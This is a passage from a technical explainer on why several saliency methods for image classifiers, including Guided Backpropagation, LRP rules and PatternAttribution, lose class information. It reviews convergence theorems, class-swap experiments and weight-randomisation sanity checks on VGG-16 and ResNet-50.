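The theorem assumes random filters, so it doesn't apply directly to a trained network. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues instead give an approximate explanation in two parts.

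The trained filters in the convolutional layers respond to only a small part of the space of possible patches, and a patch that activates no filter disappears from the map. Most first-layer filters detect edges, so flat areas of wall or sky disappear. Later layers remove more patches, including some edges in the background. The remaining patches form a partial copy of the image, so the maps look much like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation suppressed some background edges that a simple edge detector kept.

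The second part explains why the class drops out. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a dense layer, and the signal for every class has to pass through its neurons. Let $G_m(x)$ be the Guided Backpropagation map that starts from neuron $m$ of this dense layer, and $r_{m,k}$ the signal that reaches this neuron from logit $k$. The map for the class is then

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_m \sigma(r_{m,k})\,G_m(x), \qquad Z_k = \sum_m \sigma(r_{m,k})$$

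This is a weighted average of the neurons' maps, and the class affects only the weights. If all the maps $G_m$ are nearly the same picture $F(x)$, so is every weighted average of them, and the class has almost no effect. The backward ReLU is essential because it keeps the weights from being negative. With signed weights, the common picture could cancel and leave the differences between neurons, as it does in the gradient of $A$ in the toy network.

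The weak point is the claim that the neurons' maps are nearly the same. Nie and colleagues support it with histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen neurons, which look like almost the same narrow bell curve. But a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input. Two neurons with the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but respond to opposite inputs. The maps could still be similar, since each one adds up many positive signals through the same masks, but for trained networks the evidence has to come from the maps themselves, not the histograms.

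The steps in the whole argument have quite different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Filters that fire on a patch point along it on average | Proved for random normal weights |
| The map approximates the whole image | Proved for many filters, with equal patch lengths and borders ignored |
| The same happens in deep random networks | Approximate derivation, supported by pictures from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
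| Trained convolutional layers remove some patches | Informal argument, supported by experiments |
| Neurons in the first dense layer give nearly the same map | Assumption based on two histograms |

### The experiments on VGG-16

Nie and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images to test how much the maps change with the class. For each image, they picked two logits at random, made a map for each logit, and measured the distance between the normalised maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. In the trained network, DeconvNet's distance was slightly larger than Guided Backpropagation's.

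This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change from class to class. It's much weaker evidence that the gradient's maps mark the right parts of the image, because the distance between them was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, which hasn't been trained to recognize any class. Two patterns of random speckle also differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel.

This may also explain a disagreement with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that even the gradient's maps barely change with the chosen neuron. They judged by eye, and two speckled patches over the same house look alike even though the pixel-by-pixel distance between the maps would be large.

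Nie and colleagues next changed the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, using a standard gradient-based attack, until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. The two photographs look the same to a person, so we'd expect this result if those two methods mostly reproduce the image. A map that explained the decision should give some sign of why the network now labels the image a hat.

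The last experiment shows which layers shape the picture. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left random weights in all the layers above it. As they included more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once they had reached the last group of convolutional layers, it made almost no difference whether the dense layers were trained or random.

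They also tried the reverse, giving random weights to one layer of an otherwise trained network. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the picture. Randomising a middle layer gave a clean picture with a lot of background, and randomising one near the top of the convolutional stack gave a clean one without background.

So the maps do depend on what the network has learned, mainly in its early layers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, from the same year, reached the broader conclusion that the maps look largely independent of the network's parameters, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises it. The 2026 paper classes this as an experimental finding, not a theorem. The results from partly trained networks support the narrower claim that the dense layers, which turn features into class scores, have little effect on the maps.

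On ResNet-50, the results were similar apart from a grid-like texture, which Nie and colleagues tentatively attributed to the network's shortcut connections. ResNet-50's only dense layer outputs the logits, so the explanation based on VGG-16's first dense layer can't apply to it in the same form.

People also struggle to tell which class these maps are for. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps made with AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs with exactly two labelled categories, and asked which category each map was for. With Guided Backpropagation, they were right in 44.44% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. They were right in 53.33% of cases with DeconvNet, although its pictures are less attractive, and in 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. In 2025, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still described Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as not class-discriminative.

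### Class information under the common picture

Nie and colleagues went further and called what the method does "unrelated to the network decisions". Gu and Tresp (2019) disagreed in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, where they argued that the maps contain information about the class but that the usual way of drawing them hides it.

They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and chose photographs with objects from several classes. For each pair of classes in a photograph, they made two Guided Backpropagation maps and compared them in two ways:

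- They reduced each map to a yes or no at every pixel, depending on whether its value was positive. The two maps agreed at nearly every pixel.
- They took the average value of each map before normalising it, and divided the difference between the two averages by the larger one. The result ranged from 0 to 0.8.

The first result is consistent with Nie and colleagues' account, in which the same patches remain for every class. The second is weaker evidence for class information than it seems, because a difference in overall strength doesn't show where the evidence for either class is. If one map were the other multiplied by five, the averages would differ by 0.8, but both maps would mark the same pixels in the same proportions.

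The correction that Gu and Tresp propose does get at the proportions. For target class $k$ and comparison class $m$, they divide each map by its total, subtract one from the other, and keep the positive part:

$$D^{k} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s^{k}}{|s^{k}|} - \frac{s^{m}}{|s^{m}|}\right)$$

They do this separately for the red, green and blue channels. If they used one total for all three, a class whose map was weak in red could lose every red pixel in the subtraction.

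In the toy network, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the image (1, 1) are (4, 2) for $A$ and (2, 4) for $B$. Dividing each map by its total gives (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The corrected maps are (1/3, 0) for $A$ and (0, 1/3) for $B$, and each marks the correct pixel for its class. For the image (1, −1), however, the map for $B$ is all zeros, so we can't divide it by its total.

Gu and Tresp tested the correction on ImageNet photographs altered with three kinds of attack. The uncorrected maps looked the same for a clean photograph and its altered version. With the correction, the map for a correctly labelled sheepdog marked the head, while the maps for the wrong labels marked the background and parts of the body. When an attack changed the predicted label from vulture to kite, the corrected map marked the wings.

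They also disturbed the highest-ranked pixels of attacked photographs and recorded how often VGG-16 returned to the right label. Disturbing the pixels ranked highest by the corrected maps restored more of its accuracy than using the rankings from other methods. This suggests that the corrected maps highlight pixels that contribute to the wrong label, but the experiment doesn't test whether the maps separate two real objects in one photograph.

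Gu and Tresp say that the subtraction explains the difference between two logits. That would be true for the gradient but not for Guided Backpropagation, as the toy network showed, so the corrected map has no exact meaning in terms of the logits. The map also depends on the comparison class, so "zebra" minus "elephant" can differ from "zebra" minus "horse".

*Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar subtraction on face-recognition networks to find which parts of one person's face distinguish it from another's. It also reports that the unsubtracted maps differ between people but are consistent across photographs of the same person. This doesn't show that the maps respond to the class, because a method that responded only to the photograph, whatever the class, would give the same result. The subtraction is more informative because it compares the maps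 for two classes on the same photograph.

The findings of Nie and colleagues and of Gu and Tresp are compatible. Suppose the "zebra" map has a value of 103 on the zebra and 100 on the elephant, and the "elephant" map has the reverse. If the two animals cover equal areas, the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.9996 and nobody could tell them apart by eye. Yet subtracting the "elephant" map from the "zebra" map leaves positive values only on the zebra. "Unrelated to the network decisions" is therefore too strong a description for a trained network, but a user who looks at a single map will see almost nothing of the part that depends on the class.

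However, a difference between two maps isn't necessarily evidence for a class. In the random network, the small part that varies between classes is only noise from the limited number of filters, and subtraction would bring that out too. Gu and Tresp didn't check for this by applying their correction to a VGG-16 with random dense layers.

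## Why do PatternAttribution and some LRP rules lose the class?

Each layer mixes the signals that pass back through it. If a layer mixes them using only non-negative shares, the layers below can't undo the mixing, so the starting class matters less and less as the signals move toward the input. Sixt and colleagues proved this for LRP's z+-rule. They had no full proof for the other αβ-rules, PatternNet or PatternAttribution, but they measured the same effect.

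### A chain of non-negative matrices

Under the z+-rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that contributed positively to it. Let $Z_l$ hold these shares for layer $l$, with one column for each neuron that is handing relevance down. No share is negative, and without biases each column adds up to 1. For the target class $k$ with logit $f_k$, the map is

$$R = Z_1\, Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_k\, f_k$$

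As in the gradient, the class enters only at the far right.

Each column of the product $Z_1 \cdots Z_l$ is the map we get by starting with one unit of relevance at a single neuron in layer $l$. The map for a neuron one layer higher is an average of these maps, weighted by that neuron's shares. Averages of the same few maps look more alike than the maps themselves, and each further layer averages them again.

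The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns inside this cone, so the cone can only narrow or stay the same. If it narrows to a single line, every starting vector ends up pointing in the same direction.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, which pass down shares of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). One class starts at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1):

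| Layers passed | Map for one class | Map for the other | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5/9, 4/9) | (4/9, 5/9) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14/27, 13/27) | (13/27, 14/27) | 0.997 |

The gap between the two pixels shrinks to a third at every layer, and after three layers both maps are nearly (1/2, 1/2). The lower layer of the earlier toy network has these shares for the image (1, 1), so its z+-rule maps, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.80.

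This example covers only non-negative chains. A layer with negative entries can separate the classes again. In the toy network's gradient, the top layer sends (2, −1) to the hidden units for $A$ and (−1, 2) for $B$, which have a cosine similarity of −0.8. The lower layer then mixes them into (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are orthogonal because the negative values offset the mixing.

### The theorem and its conditions

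A rank-1 matrix is one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues concerns an endless sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ of limited size, which settles down to a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product converges to a rank-1 matrix:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T$$

Similar results for square matrices date from 1976 and 2006. The new proof extends them to layers of different sizes.

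Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$. The product in the brackets is a single number, so $v$ affects only the strength and sign of the result. With the z+-rule, where every column adds up to 1, the map for class $k$ is $f_k$ times $c$. Software usually rescales a map before drawing it, which removes the difference in strength. A class with a negative logit gets the same picture with its sign reversed.

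The shares in $Z_l$ depend on the neurons' activations, so each photograph has its own $c$. The maps can therefore follow the photograph's outlines closely without depending on the class.

The proof tracks the two least similar columns of the product. Let $s_n$ be the cosine similarity between them after $n$ matrices.

1. Every new column is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so no two new columns can be less similar than the least similar old pair. Therefore $s_{n+1} \geq s_n$.
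2. A cosine can't exceed 1, so $s_n$ must approach some limit.
3. If that limit were below 1, the mixing would keep multiplying $s_n$ by a factor noticeably greater than 1, and it would eventually exceed 1. The only exceptions are the cases that the theorem excludes.

Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no non-zero entry in the same place. In a network, such columns correspond to two neurons with no positive contributor in common. The simplest example is a layer in which every neuron passes all its relevance to its own single input. Such a layer doesn't mix relevance between neurons, so any number of them would keep the classes distinct. In a dense layer, by contrast, each neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and Sixt and colleagues state that the z+-rule's matrices for dense layers meet the conditions.

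Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. The chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical to within rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed this only slightly. But the simulation treated every convolution filter as covering a single position, so it shows how fast the channels at one position converge, not how fast a whole image does.

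Recurrent networks apply the same layers at each step of a sequence, so they form long chains of layers when written out in full. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect these methods to lose the class there too, although Sixt and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Why convolutions slow the effect

In a convolutional layer, two neurons that receive separate patches share no inputs. Their columns are therefore orthogonal, so the theorem doesn't apply to the layer as a whole.

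The clearest case is a 1×1 convolution, whose filters combine only the channels at a single position. Over many such layers, the relevance across the channels at each position converges to a fixed direction, but relevance never moves between positions. Suppose one class sends three units of relevance to the left half of the picture and one to the right, and another class does the reverse. The detail within each half becomes the same for both classes, but the left half stays brighter for the first class and the right half for the second.

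Because 3×3 filters overlap, relevance spreads sideways by one position per layer. Neurons in opposite corners of a 7×7 grid share an input after three such layers, while on a 56×56 grid this takes 28. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a 7×7 grid, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image there. In the lower layers, where the grids are larger, convergence is mostly local.

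VGG-16 has three dense layers between its last convolution and the logits. If all three use the z+-rule, much of the mixing happens before the relevance reaches a convolutional layer. The developers of LRP had noticed a similar problem. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2018 review by Montavon and colleagues, which recommends using fewer dense layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

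### PatternNet and power iteration

PatternNet's matrices can contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Sixt and colleagues explain its convergence by the way it computes patterns. For a linear neuron with weights $w$ and output $y = w^T x$, the covariance between input and output is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs. The pattern is therefore

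$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w}$$

Power iteration is a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. It starts from any vector, multiplies it by $\Sigma$, rescales the result and repeats. Each step stretches the vector most along that direction, so the vector soon points that way. Apart from scaling, a neuron's pattern is the result of one step of power iteration starting from its weights. All the neurons in a dense layer share the same inputs, so all their patterns lean towards the direction in which those inputs vary most.

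For example, two inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have nine times as much variance along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Suppose two neurons have the weights (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. After a single step, their patterns are (1.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 1.33), with a cosine similarity of +0.8. Weights of exactly (1, −1) would keep their direction, but if they leaned even slightly towards (1, 1), repeated steps would turn them almost completely to that direction.

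Sixt and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A rank-1 matrix has only one nonzero singular value. In almost every layer's pattern matrix, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest. Multiplying such matrices together soon produces a matrix that stretches vectors mostly in a single direction.

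Their derivation differs slightly from the method they analyse. For neurons with a ReLU, they take every average over the inputs that make the neuron fire, whereas Kindermans and colleagues average the output over all inputs. This means the original formula adds a positive multiple of the neuron's average input to the pattern before scaling. In layers that follow a ReLU, the average input has no negative values, so the extra term probably makes the patterns even more alike.

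Convergence may not count as a failure for PatternNet, which aims to recover the signal in the input. Sixt and colleagues note that if the signal lies in one direction, the chain should converge to that direction. Convergence is still a problem for anyone who reads the saliency map as an explanation of one class.

### PatternAttribution: evidence without a proof

PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the weights, entry by entry, which can reverse the effect of the power-iteration step. In the example above, the products are (1.33, −0.33) and (−0.33, 1.33), with a cosine similarity of −0.47, so the negative signs return and the two neurons are distinct again. The convergence argument for PatternNet therefore doesn't apply to PatternAttribution, and Sixt and colleagues say they couldn't prove that it converges.

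They looked at the singular values instead. If $A_l$ now holds the patterns in the same arrangement as the weights in $W_l$, each layer's matrix is

$$(W_l \odot A_l)^T = U_l\, \Sigma_l\, V_l$$

where $\Sigma_l$ now holds the singular values, and $U_l$ and $V_l$ are rotations, possibly with reflections. A long product favours one direction if two things are true. The largest singular value in each layer must be well above the second, and the direction that one layer stretches most must feed into the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if five layers each stretch one direction three times as much as any other and all five line up, the product stretches it 243 times as much. If they don't line up, one layer can offset another.

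To measure both conditions together, they computed a matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers:

$$T_l = \sqrt{\Sigma_l}\; V_l\, U_{l+1} \sqrt{\Sigma_{l+1}}$$

In VGG-16, the largest singular value stood out considerably more for the weights multiplied by patterns, as in PatternAttribution, than for the plain weights. For the plain weights, the ratio of the largest to the second-largest singular value fell from single layers to pairs of layers, which suggests that neighbouring layers are poorly aligned. For PatternAttribution, the ratio rose in some layers, which suggests better alignment.

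This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the z+-rule because the ratio rose only in some layers, and the calculation cut each 3×3 filter into 1×1 pieces, which ignores how relevance spreads between positions. Sixt and colleagues also warn that they used only one set of patterns. Patterns depend on the network and the data used to fit them, so another set could converge faster or more slowly.

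### Measuring convergence directly

Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure that needs no assumptions about the matrices, called cosine similarity convergence. It works like this:

1. Run an image through the network and choose a layer $k$.
2. Replace the relevance in that layer with a vector of random numbers, $v_1$, and send it down with the method's usual rule.
3. Do the same with another random vector, $v_2$.
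4. At each lower layer $l$, compute the cosine similarity between the two results, $r_l(v_1)$ and $r_l(v_2)$:

$$\frac{r_l(v_1)^T\, r_l(v_2)}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\;\lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert}$$

If the chain of matrices between $k$ and $l$ has rank 1, both results lie along the same line. Their cosine is then 1, or −1 if the random vectors give the common direction opposite signs. Comparing them takes less computation than finding the singular values of the whole chain, because the full matrix would be very large.

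They used 200 validation images and five random vectors for each, and tested three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet. The third was a small network for CIFAR-10 with four convolutional and two dense layers. Starting from the final layer, they found the following:

| Method | Convergence towards the pixels |
|---|---|
| LRP, z+-rule | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 on the CIFAR-10 network |
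| PatternNet | Among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential; at least 0.99 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| LRP, z-rule | None |
| DeepLIFT | None |

Guided Backpropagation, which the theorem doesn't cover, also reached at least 0.99.

The CIFAR-10 result is the most surprising because the theorem concerns infinitely long chains, and this network has only six layers with weights. The two-neuron example would need seven layers to pass 0.999999. The CIFAR-10 result also counts against the suggestion in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that the effect might matter only in very deep networks.

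In convolutional layers, the measure compares the channels at each position separately and takes the median. A median near 1 means that the relevance at a typical position points in a fixed direction, but the brightness of different positions could still vary, as in the example with 1×1 convolutions. To show that the whole map stays the same, we also need to compare finished maps for different classes. Sixt and colleagues did this, and the maps from the converging methods were almost identical.

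The values at the pixels are also less informative, because having only three channels per pixel is enough to make the similarity jump there. They therefore plotted the full spread of values at the first convolutional layer.

### What negative relevance preserves, and what it costs

The z-rule keeps every negative contribution at its full size. In a ReLU network it equals gradient times input, and the plain gradient has the same mixture of positive and negative weights. Sixt and colleagues measured no convergence for the z-rule, though they don't prove that chains of matrices with mixed signs never converge. The drawback of the z-rule is that its saliency maps are speckled.

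The αβ-rule with β above zero also passes negative relevance down, but the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converges, so negative entries alone are not enough to prevent convergence. In a simulation with random matrices, chains still converged when the weight on the negative part was below about 4. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested α = 5 and β = 4, which converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

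The noise seems to come from the rule's arithmetic. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes down +2 and −1, a total magnitude of 3. With α = 5 and β = 4, it passes down +5 and −4, a total of 9, although the sum is still 1. After several layers, the map can be a small remainder of very large amounts that cancel, which makes small differences between neighbouring pixels look large.

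DeepLIFT keeps the class in another way. This method, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, compares the image with a reference, such as an all-zero image or a blurred copy, and explains the difference between the two logits. It tracks separate relevances for increases and decreases from the reference. For neurons whose activation increased, the rule at a linear layer is

$$r_l^{+} = M_{>0} \odot \left(W_+^T\, r_{l+1}^{+} + W_-^T\, r_{l+1}^{-}\right)$$

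Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and the mask $M_{>0}$ selects the neurons that increased. The term with $W_-$ lets the relevance for decreases affect the relevance for increases. A matching rule applies to neurons that decreased.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this crossing matters by removing it, so that the positive weights form one chain and the negative weights another. The chain of positive weights is non-negative, and the product of two non-positive matrices is also non-negative, so both chains should converge. Both converged as fast as the z+-rule, although on ResNet-50 numerical errors produced a similarity of 0 in the lowest layers. This test is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in the crossing.

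The same happens in the toy network. With an all-zero reference and the image (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives the correct maps, (3, 0) for $A$ and (0, 3) for $B$. Without the crossing, the −1 between $h_2$ and $A$ disappears, and the maps become (4, 2) and (2, 4), the same as Guided Backpropagation's.

### Could shared masks be the cause instead?

Gu and colleagues proposed a different explanation two years before the convergence paper appeared at a conference. They made LRP maps for each network's three highest-scoring classes and for a mixture of ten classes picked at random from its top 100. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for a given image were almost identical.

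They blamed the ReLU masks and max-pooling switches, which the forward pass sets before anyone chooses a class. An inactive neuron receives no relevance whichever class is chosen, and at max-pooling only the largest value in each window receives any. The same neurons therefore carry relevance for every class and determine which pixels can appear in the map. Gu and colleagues extended this explanation to DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient.

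Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation in a single sentence that slightly misstates it. They say that "missing" masks and switches aren't the cause, but Gu and colleagues blamed masks that are present and shared across classes. Sixt and colleagues' theory and measurements provide a better argument: the gradient also uses the same masks and switches for every class, yet it doesn't converge.

Shared masks determine which neurons carry a signal, but not how much each one carries. In the toy network with the image (1, 1), both ReLUs are open for both classes, so the masks are identical. The z-rule still gives (3, 0) and (0, 3), while the z+-rule gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Maps can also lose the class without masks. The two-neuron chain has no masks or switches, and its maps become nearly identical within three layers.

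It is uncertain how much the gradient's maps change with the class. Gu and colleagues relied on Mahendran and Vedaldi's judgement that they barely change, and the differences that Nie and colleagues later measured may be partly speckle. The masks probably explain why the same areas stay dark in all these maps, but they can't explain why the bright areas keep the same proportions.

### Later replies

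The most detailed response from LRP's developers addresses the tests rather than the theorem. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to judging a method by how much its maps change when the upper layers' weights are randomized. They argue that if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark before and after randomization.

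They demonstrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomising the rest, using five sets of random weights. The composite LRP maps kept much of their structure. Flat areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish stayed visible. They also argue that neurons with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output whatever the weights in the layers above.

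A pixel that the lower layers don't respond to is irrelevant to both zebra and elephant, so their maps should be somewhat similar. This better supports the masks explanation, but again only for the dark areas. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a product of non-negative matrices converges, and changing the target class involves no random weights.

Sixt and Landgraf traced the non-negative matrices to the z+-rule's choice of root points, which Deep Taylor Decomposition hardly restricts. They also point out that if someone retrained only the final layers of a network for a new task, the z+-rule's maps would not change, so the maps could not explain the new model.

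In 2025, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* argued that the theorem is too narrow, since it doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, and too strong, since it implies that maps are unaffected by any change in the top layers. In its experiments on VGG-16, random top-layer weights left the maps largely intact, but setting most of the weights to zero, which left only 0.25% of the inputs in dense layers, damaged them badly. This damage contradicts the theorem less than it seems to, because with so few inputs left, two neurons may have no positive contributor in common, or a neuron may have none at all, and the theorem excludes both cases. The convolutional layers below also converge only gradually across the picture, so a drastic change above them can still alter which regions are bright.

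## What happens on one network when the class or the weights are changed?

The convergence measure in the previous section starts from random vectors, which people don't do when they use a saliency method. Two other tests compare finished maps for the same image before and after one change. The first test changes the target class, and the second replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers.

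### Changing the target class

Gu and colleagues changed the class by computing LRP maps for each network's three highest-scoring classes. Within each network, the maps were nearly identical. They used the bounded-input rule in the first convolutional layer and the z+-rule in every layer above it, including the dense ones. They divided the relevance evenly at GoogLeNet's average pooling. AlexNet gave blurry maps, and VGG-16 gave sharper ones than GoogLeNet.

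They judged the maps by eye on example photographs. A network's top three classes are often close relatives, such as three breeds of dog, so the maps for those classes ought to look alike. They also made a map for a random mixture of ten classes from the top 100, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and they could fill much of the top 100 for a photograph of a dog.

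Sixt and colleagues chose the second class from all the logits. For 200 ImageNet validation images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random logit. They scored each pair by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures one small window at a time:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{c_1 + \bar a^2 + \bar b^2}\;\times\;\frac{c_2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(a,b)}{c_2 + \operatorname{var}(a) + \operatorname{var}(b)}$$

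$a$ and $b$ are the pixel values in the two windows. The first factor compares their averages, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and the second compares their patterns, using their variances and covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and unrelated patterns score close to 0.

The methods that converge, in the sense of the previous section, produced almost identical maps for the two logits, with an SSIM very close to 1. They include Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, the z+-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The other methods, among them the z-rule and DeepLIFT, had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8. The αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 is a borderline case because it converged only weakly on VGG-16. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

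Sixt and colleagues used the z+-rule on VGG-16 to make saliency maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371. If that is an average over the pixels, the maps differ by about 0.04% of the full brightness range, which no viewer could see. The maps could still contain a faint class-dependent part, like the one Gu and Tresp recovered from Guided Backpropagation by subtraction.

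A score between 0.4 and 0.8 is harder to interpret, because maps that contain no information about the class can also score in this range. Suppose a method produces the same image for every class but adds independent noise each time, with the same variance as the image. The covariance between two such maps is then half the variance of each, so the second factor of SSIM is about 0.5. If the maps' averages are equal, the whole score is also about 0.5, which is well inside the second group's range. Nie and colleagues' class-swap distances for the gradient have the same weakness.

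### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't help find the network's faults. They worked mainly with Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and with small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

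The main version is cascading randomisation:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer that outputs the logits with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next block of layers down, keeping the blocks above it random, and continue until the whole network is random. Inception v3 takes 17 steps.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained.

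The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did, but Adebayo and colleagues reported that the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any step. They also made Guided Backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray with two versions of a network that estimates a child's bone age, one trained and one with completely random weights. They could hardly tell the two maps apart.

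These results are overstated because a bug in the original code kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed the bug. The X-ray comparison, in which every layer was random, may need the same caution. However, in Sixt and colleagues' own run on VGG-16, the map still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks.

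Adebayo and colleagues had reported failures only for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Sixt and colleagues added PatternAttribution, Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP with the αβ-rule. The methods fell into the same two groups as in the random-logit test, and in the group that failed, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already shown an LRP map on VGG-16 in which the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods they tried that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation, as did DeepLIFT.

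PatternAttribution's map did change in one respect when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer. Its sign reversed, so areas that had counted as evidence for the class now counted against it. This fits rank-1 convergence, under which the last layer controls only the map's strength and sign. The maps from the z+-rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition also reversed sometimes. For these two, Sixt and colleagues also computed the SSIM with the inverted map and kept the higher score, because an inverted map still shows the same picture.

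The result for the z-rule is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues tested its equivalent, gradient times input, and could still make out the bird in their test photograph after randomising several blocks. They scored the maps by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the pixel values, but with the signs kept it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

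A row of eight pixels shows how two maps can be uncorrelated with their signs and perfectly correlated without them. Suppose the first four pixels have the value 4 and the rest 0, like a bright digit on a black background. The gradient on the bright pixels is (1, 1, −1, −1) before randomisation and (1, −1, 1, −1) afterwards. Multiplying it by the input gives the maps (4, 4, −4, −4) and (4, −4, 4, −4), each followed by zeros. Their correlation is 0 with signs and 1 without, because the outline of the digit comes entirely from the input and only the signs come from the network. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors. The structure of the image still dominated the results.

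Putting the two tests together:

| Method | Different target class | Random weights in the upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Nearly the same map | Nearly the same map |
| PatternAttribution | Nearly the same map | Same picture, sign can reverse |
| LRP, z+-rule | Nearly the same map | Same picture, sign can reverse |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Nearly the same map | Nearly the same map |
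| LRP, z-rule | Different map | Signs change, outlines can remain |
| DeepLIFT | Different map | Different map |

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test in which they shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The gradient's maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still had positive values over most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map would probably find it plausible.

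### Why a faithful map may partly survive

Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP do badly in the test that randomises a network's weights, yet they beat the gradient in tests that blur the highest-ranked parts of an image and measure how far the class's probability falls. Binder and colleagues examined this contradiction and concluded that it came partly from flaws in the randomisation test.

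Their first objection is that a method could get an excellent score by ignoring the network and drawing random speckle. They proved that, among maps whose patterns don't correlate negatively, the expected SSIM is lowest when the patterns are uncorrelated. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration supports this, since two random masks had an average SSIM below 0.001.

Changing the measure doesn't help. Binder and colleagues also scaled each map to an average squared value of 1, then measured the average squared difference between maps. Identical maps score 0, and two unrelated noise maps that average zero score 2. The difference between gradient maps from trained and randomised networks was close to 2, so the score can't separate the effect of the new weights from the noise already in the maps.

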